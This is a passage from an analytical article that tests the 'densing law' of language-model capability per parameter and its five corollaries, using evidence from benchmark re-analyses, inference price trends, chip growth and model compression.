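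Li's comparison with other tests supports the distinction between skills and facts. At a fixed size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Developers published these scores for their own models, with 10 to 30 models per test, and training aimed at the tests could account for some of the gains. Still, the ordering fits the idea that small models have become better at reasoning without learning many more facts.

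Benjamin and Lawrence independently re-analyzed the 96 models in an earlier version of Li's paper and confirmed its flat trend. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the variants that reason before answering, and tried two ways of scoring. The monthly change was never more than 0.004 in either direction, about a third of what the law predicted.

They also found serious faults in the paper. Li's code raised negative scores in each tier to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and this made small models look better than they were. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion parameters.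 Li's current version no longer penalises wrong answers, so negative scores don't occur. The flat trend is robust even though the estimates of closed models' sizes are fragile.

Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence reject that description, arguing that the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts. Their objection is fair if the law is only a trend on five benchmarks, four of which mainly test reasoning, mathematics or programming. But Xiao and colleagues chose the fifth, MMLU, specifically to represent knowledge, and they describe density as a measure of a model's abilities per parameter. Li's result does refute the broader claim that all of a model's capabilities per parameter double every few months.

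Benjamin and Lawrence call the original study "very suspect". They object to its tiny in-house reference models, to confounders it doesn't control for and to its statistical choices, but they don't explain these objections in detail. The overtraining calculation and the experiments on test practice support the complaint about confounders. Both make it risky to treat 3.3 months as the pace at which training methods improve, though neither shows that the rise in density is an illusion.

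## Testing the five corollaries

Xiao and colleagues draw five corollaries from the law. The claims that running costs fall exponentially and that density growth multiplies with progress in chips follow from the trend, given some further assumptions. The claims about ChatGPT and about compressed models rest on separate measurements. The fifth corollary is a recommendation to aim for density.

### Running costs

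Halving a model's parameters also halves the computation per token, so Xiao and colleagues expect running costs at a given capability to fall exponentially. The reasoning is sound, but the estimate should use the rate at which model size falls at a fixed score. On MMLU, that rate has been only about half the growth rate of record density since mid-2024.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence is the price of models at least as good as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075 in August 2024, 266.7 times less. They estimate that the price halved about every 2.6 months. Density doubling every 3.3 months accounts for a factor of 2^(20/3.3), or about 67, over those 20 months. They credit the remaining factor of about 4 to better serving software, though cheaper chips and thinner profit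 margins could also have contributed.

This result depends heavily on the starting price. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what it charged for its earlier GPT-3.5 models. Three months of density growth would have cut the price by less than half. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credits the reduction to "system-wide optimizations" and doesn't mention whether the new model was smaller. Counting from $2, the price fell by a factor of 26.7 in 17 months, while density growth alone would imply a factor of 36.

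The final price is also somewhat low because it covers only input, the tokens a model reads. *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) lists output at $0.30 per million tokens. At the commonly used ratio of three input tokens to one output token, the average price was $0.13 per million tokens.

| Starting price | Final price | Months | Price fall | Fall implied by density growth | Factor left over |
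|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.075 (input only) | 20 | 267 times | 67 times | 4.0 |
| $20 | $0.13 (mixed) | 20 | 152 times | 67 times | 2.3 |
| $2 | $0.075 (input only) | 17 | 27 times | 36 times | 0.75 |
| $2 | $0.13 (mixed) | 17 | 15 times | 36 times | 0.43 |

A leftover factor below 1 means prices fell less than density growth alone implies, even though chips and serving software were also improving. Much of the fall also had no direct connection with density, because Google reached $0.075 by cutting the input price of an existing model by 78%, a factor of 4.5.

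In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model above various benchmark scores and found the same sensitivity to the starting point. The fitted price for models that match GPT-3.5 on MMLU falls about 16-fold a year. For models that match the slightly better GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the series starts at $2, it falls about 9-fold a year. A density doubling every 3.3 months would imply a 12-fold annual fall. Even the 9-fold figure may be a little high, because the data use Gemini 1.5 Flash's August 2024 price from the model's release that May.

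Later studies cover more models and more capabilities. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score, which accounts for how many tokens each model uses. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index, adjusted for estimated capability, for all the text and code models in a large sample of listed prices. Zhu also summarises work by Emberson and Roodman on the cost of completing tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave the same 13-fold annual fall.

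| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | 1.2 to 3.8 months, median 2.1 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | 13 times | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
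| Zhu | Listed price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Zhu's figure is the outlier partly because it describes the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each capability level. But even the lowest prices in the same data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the capability required, and the main index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. The studies by Zhu and by Emberson and Roodman don't necessarily conflict, because a newer model can make a task cheaper by using fewer tokens, even if the price per token stays the same.

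In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score that December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only threefold, so each token had become roughly three times as expensive. Density is based on parameter count, so it would not reflect any of this saving.

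Gundlach and colleagues come closest to isolating the part of the price fall that density could explain. They looked at open models separately, because any company can host one and competition should keep margins thin. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics questions. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. That leaves a factor of a little over 3 a year, which halves the cost about every seven months. This roughly matches the rate at which the model size needed for a given MMLU score has fallen. However, the 90% interval for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, and the remaining factor includes better serving software as well as smaller models.

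Prices at a fixed capability have fallen very quickly, as the corollary predicts. But this decline is poor evidence for the 3.3-month figure, because developers don't publish the sizes of most of the models involved. Users of the best models also don't necessarily pay less. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, as models got larger and reasoned for longer.

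### Density growth and better chips

The effective size that a chip can run is the number of parameters it can run multiplied by their density. When two growing quantities multiply, their growth rates add up:

1/T = 1/99 + 1/767, which gives T = 88 days

Here 99 days is the doubling time of density, and 767 days (2.1 years) is the doubling time of computing power at a given chip price, according to an estimate that Xiao and colleagues cite. Chips contribute only 11% of the combined growth rate, so any error in the density figure causes an error of almost the same proportion in the result. If density at a fixed score doubles every seven months instead, the combined doubling time is five and a half months.

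The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that computing power limits model size. On phones and laptops, memory is often the tighter limit. It also assumes that developers can reach the record density at any model size the chip allows. But the record holders of 2024 were small, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B was less dense.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that runs on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. In May 2024 this was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on an index combining several benchmarks. Two years later it was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months.

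That looks much slower than 88 days, but doubling a score can take much more than a doubling of density, because scores have a ceiling and effective size doesn't. On the invented curves from the density calculation, doubling a score from 35 to 70 per cent multiplies the effective size by 26, and doubling it from 45 to 90 per cent multiplies it by about 300. Without a curve that relates this index to the size of a reference model, nobody can convert the laptop scores into densities, or use them to test the trend's prediction that effective size on unchanged hardware rises about 165-fold in two years.

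DeepSeek V4 Flash also has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, 284 billion in total. It fits on the laptop because a volunteer stored most of its parameters at about 2 bits each, and it runs fast enough because it uses only 13 billion of them per token. The density formula counts parameters, not bits, so storing them in fewer bits doesn't raise a model's density. The index scores are for the full-precision versions, which are somewhat better than the copies on the laptop.

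Qwen3.6 27B, in the same article, is a clearer sign of rising density. It scores 46 with well under half the parameters of Llama 3 70B, although unlike Llama 3 it reasons at length before it answers.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Xiao and colleagues also report that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They base this on a separate analysis that uses only MMLU and goes back to GPT-3, released in 2020. The slope rose from 0.0048 before ChatGPT to 0.0073 afterwards, so the doubling time fell from 144 to 95 days. This change doesn't follow from the law, which assumes a constant growth rate.

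The earlier slope is the weakest part of the comparison. The paper doesn't state how many models were used to fit it and gives no margin of error, and few language models of that period did well on MMLU. With so few, a single model can change the slope a lot. For example, GPT-3 scored 43.9 with 175 billion parameters. DeepMind then announced Gopher in December 2021 and the much smaller, better Chinchilla in March 2022. On the invented curves, density doubled every 14 months between GPT-3 and Gopher, but every five months between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. One or two models like these may determine whether the comparison shows a 50% acceleration or something quite different.

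The timing does not establish the cause either. Xiao and colleagues point to increased investment and to the growing number of good open models, which let researchers with few chips take part. Both explanations are plausible, but *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lists other changes that made models smaller at about the same time. One was Hoffmann and colleagues' finding, published eight months before ChatGPT, that developers had been making models too large for their training budgets. This finding would probably have raised density in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Erdil expects no further gains from correcting the mistake, because developers could do so only once.

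Erdil agrees that ChatGPT mattered. The sudden demand made running costs more important, which gave developers a reason to overtrain small models and distil large ones. If this is right, ChatGPT sped up density growth, but partly by changing how developers spent their training budgets. Growth from that change can slow again once the change is complete.

### Pruning and distillation

Developers often make a small model from a large one. Pruning removes parts of the large model, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate it. Xiao and colleagues compared five such models with the larger models they came from. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B were all less dense than their source, Llama-3.1-8B. Of the two models distilled from Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-2B was less dense than the original and Gemma-2-9B was denser.

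The researchers had expected pruning to raise density, since it is supposed to remove the parts that store the least. They attribute the opposite result to developers not training the small models enough after compression. They didn't test this explanation, for example by training one of the five models for longer.

Another possible explanation follows from the density formula. In the earlier overtraining example, extra training text raised the density of large models more than that of small ones. A compressed model can therefore be less dense than its parent even if the compression worked well. This makes the result for Gemma-2-9B, which is also one of the two densest models in the study, more impressive.

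A better test is to compare a compressed model with one of the same size trained from scratch. For its Gemma 2 report, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without distillation. The distilled version averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the other. By this standard, distillation raised density, though running the larger teacher model took extra computation.

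Newer models also suggest that compression can work well. Mistral produced its Ministral 3 family by repeatedly pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and distilling the results. The 3-billion-parameter base model scores about as well on MMLU as a Qwen3 base model of slightly more than 3 billion parameters would, judging by interpolation, so the method at least kept up with one of the strongest families of small models. Erdil guesses from their prices and speeds that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are probably distilled from larger ones.

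The effect of compression also varies between abilities. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that pruning lowers a model's performance on mathematics and code along a curve of the same shape, while question answering follows no common curve. The effect of distillation depends on the training data, the amount of training and the kind of test. Whether compression appears to raise density may therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks.

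There is good evidence for the modest version of this corollary, that compression doesn't automatically produce a denser model. But five models from two families are too few to show that compression usually fails to produce one.

### Should developers aim for density?

In the last corollary, Xiao and colleagues advise developers to stop pursuing performance alone and aim for the highest density, an approach they call a green scaling law. They argue that enlarging a model without improving its training wastes energy, and cite Llama-3.1-405B, which performs very well but requires a very large amount of computation.

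The economic argument rests on short model lifetimes. If density doubles about every three months, a competitor can soon offer similar performance with half the parameters, which leaves the original developer little time to earn back the cost of training. Adding more training text makes this worse, because training takes longer and costs more. Developers should therefore look for more efficient training methods.

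Short model lifetimes do weaken the case for overtraining. The overtrained 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example must process about 19 trillion tokens before overtraining saves compute overall. With a three-month lifetime, it would need to process more than 200 billion tokens a day. A seven-month lifetime would cut that daily figure by more than half.

Xiao and colleagues warn against long training runs on more text, but such runs raise density, which makes it an odd target for them. A target that combined training and running costs would fit their argument better.

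It is also unclear how quickly new models make old ones obsolete. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna's price per token was a fifth of GPT-5.5's. Luna scored higher on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both models and lower on the other 14. It did best on professional work and on agentic work, where a model carries out tasks in many steps. It was much worse than GPT-5.5 at recalling details from long texts, scoring 41.3% against 81.5%. Luna would be the obvious choice for many customers, but others would have good reason to keep paying for GPT-5.5. The comparison uses prices rather than model sizes, and eleven weeks of density growth would explain far less than a fivefold price cut.

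Judging by listed prices, sellers of older models seem to face only limited pressure from newer ones. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by just 7% a year, even as better models arrived at similar prices. Customers may have switched to the newer models anyway, which would shorten the time an older model earns money without affecting its price. Zhu has no sales figures for the whole period, so it's unclear whether this happened.

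The advice makes most sense for developers whose models have to run on a phone or laptop, or serve a very large number of simple requests. It makes less sense for developers who want a model to do something no existing model can, because a tiny model can be very dense and still far too weak for that. Large models also help produce dense small ones, as Gemma-2-27B did for Gemma-2-9B, so an industry that built only the densest models might soon have fewer good teachers to distil from.

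Reasoning models complicate the target further. Erdil argued in 2024 that larger models gain more from long reasoning, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count becomes a poorer measure of cost as models reason for longer. They suggest redefining density as the computation a reference model would need for a given result, divided by the computation used by the model being measured. Under that definition, a small model that needs ten times as many tokens to reach an answer would not count as efficient just because it is small.
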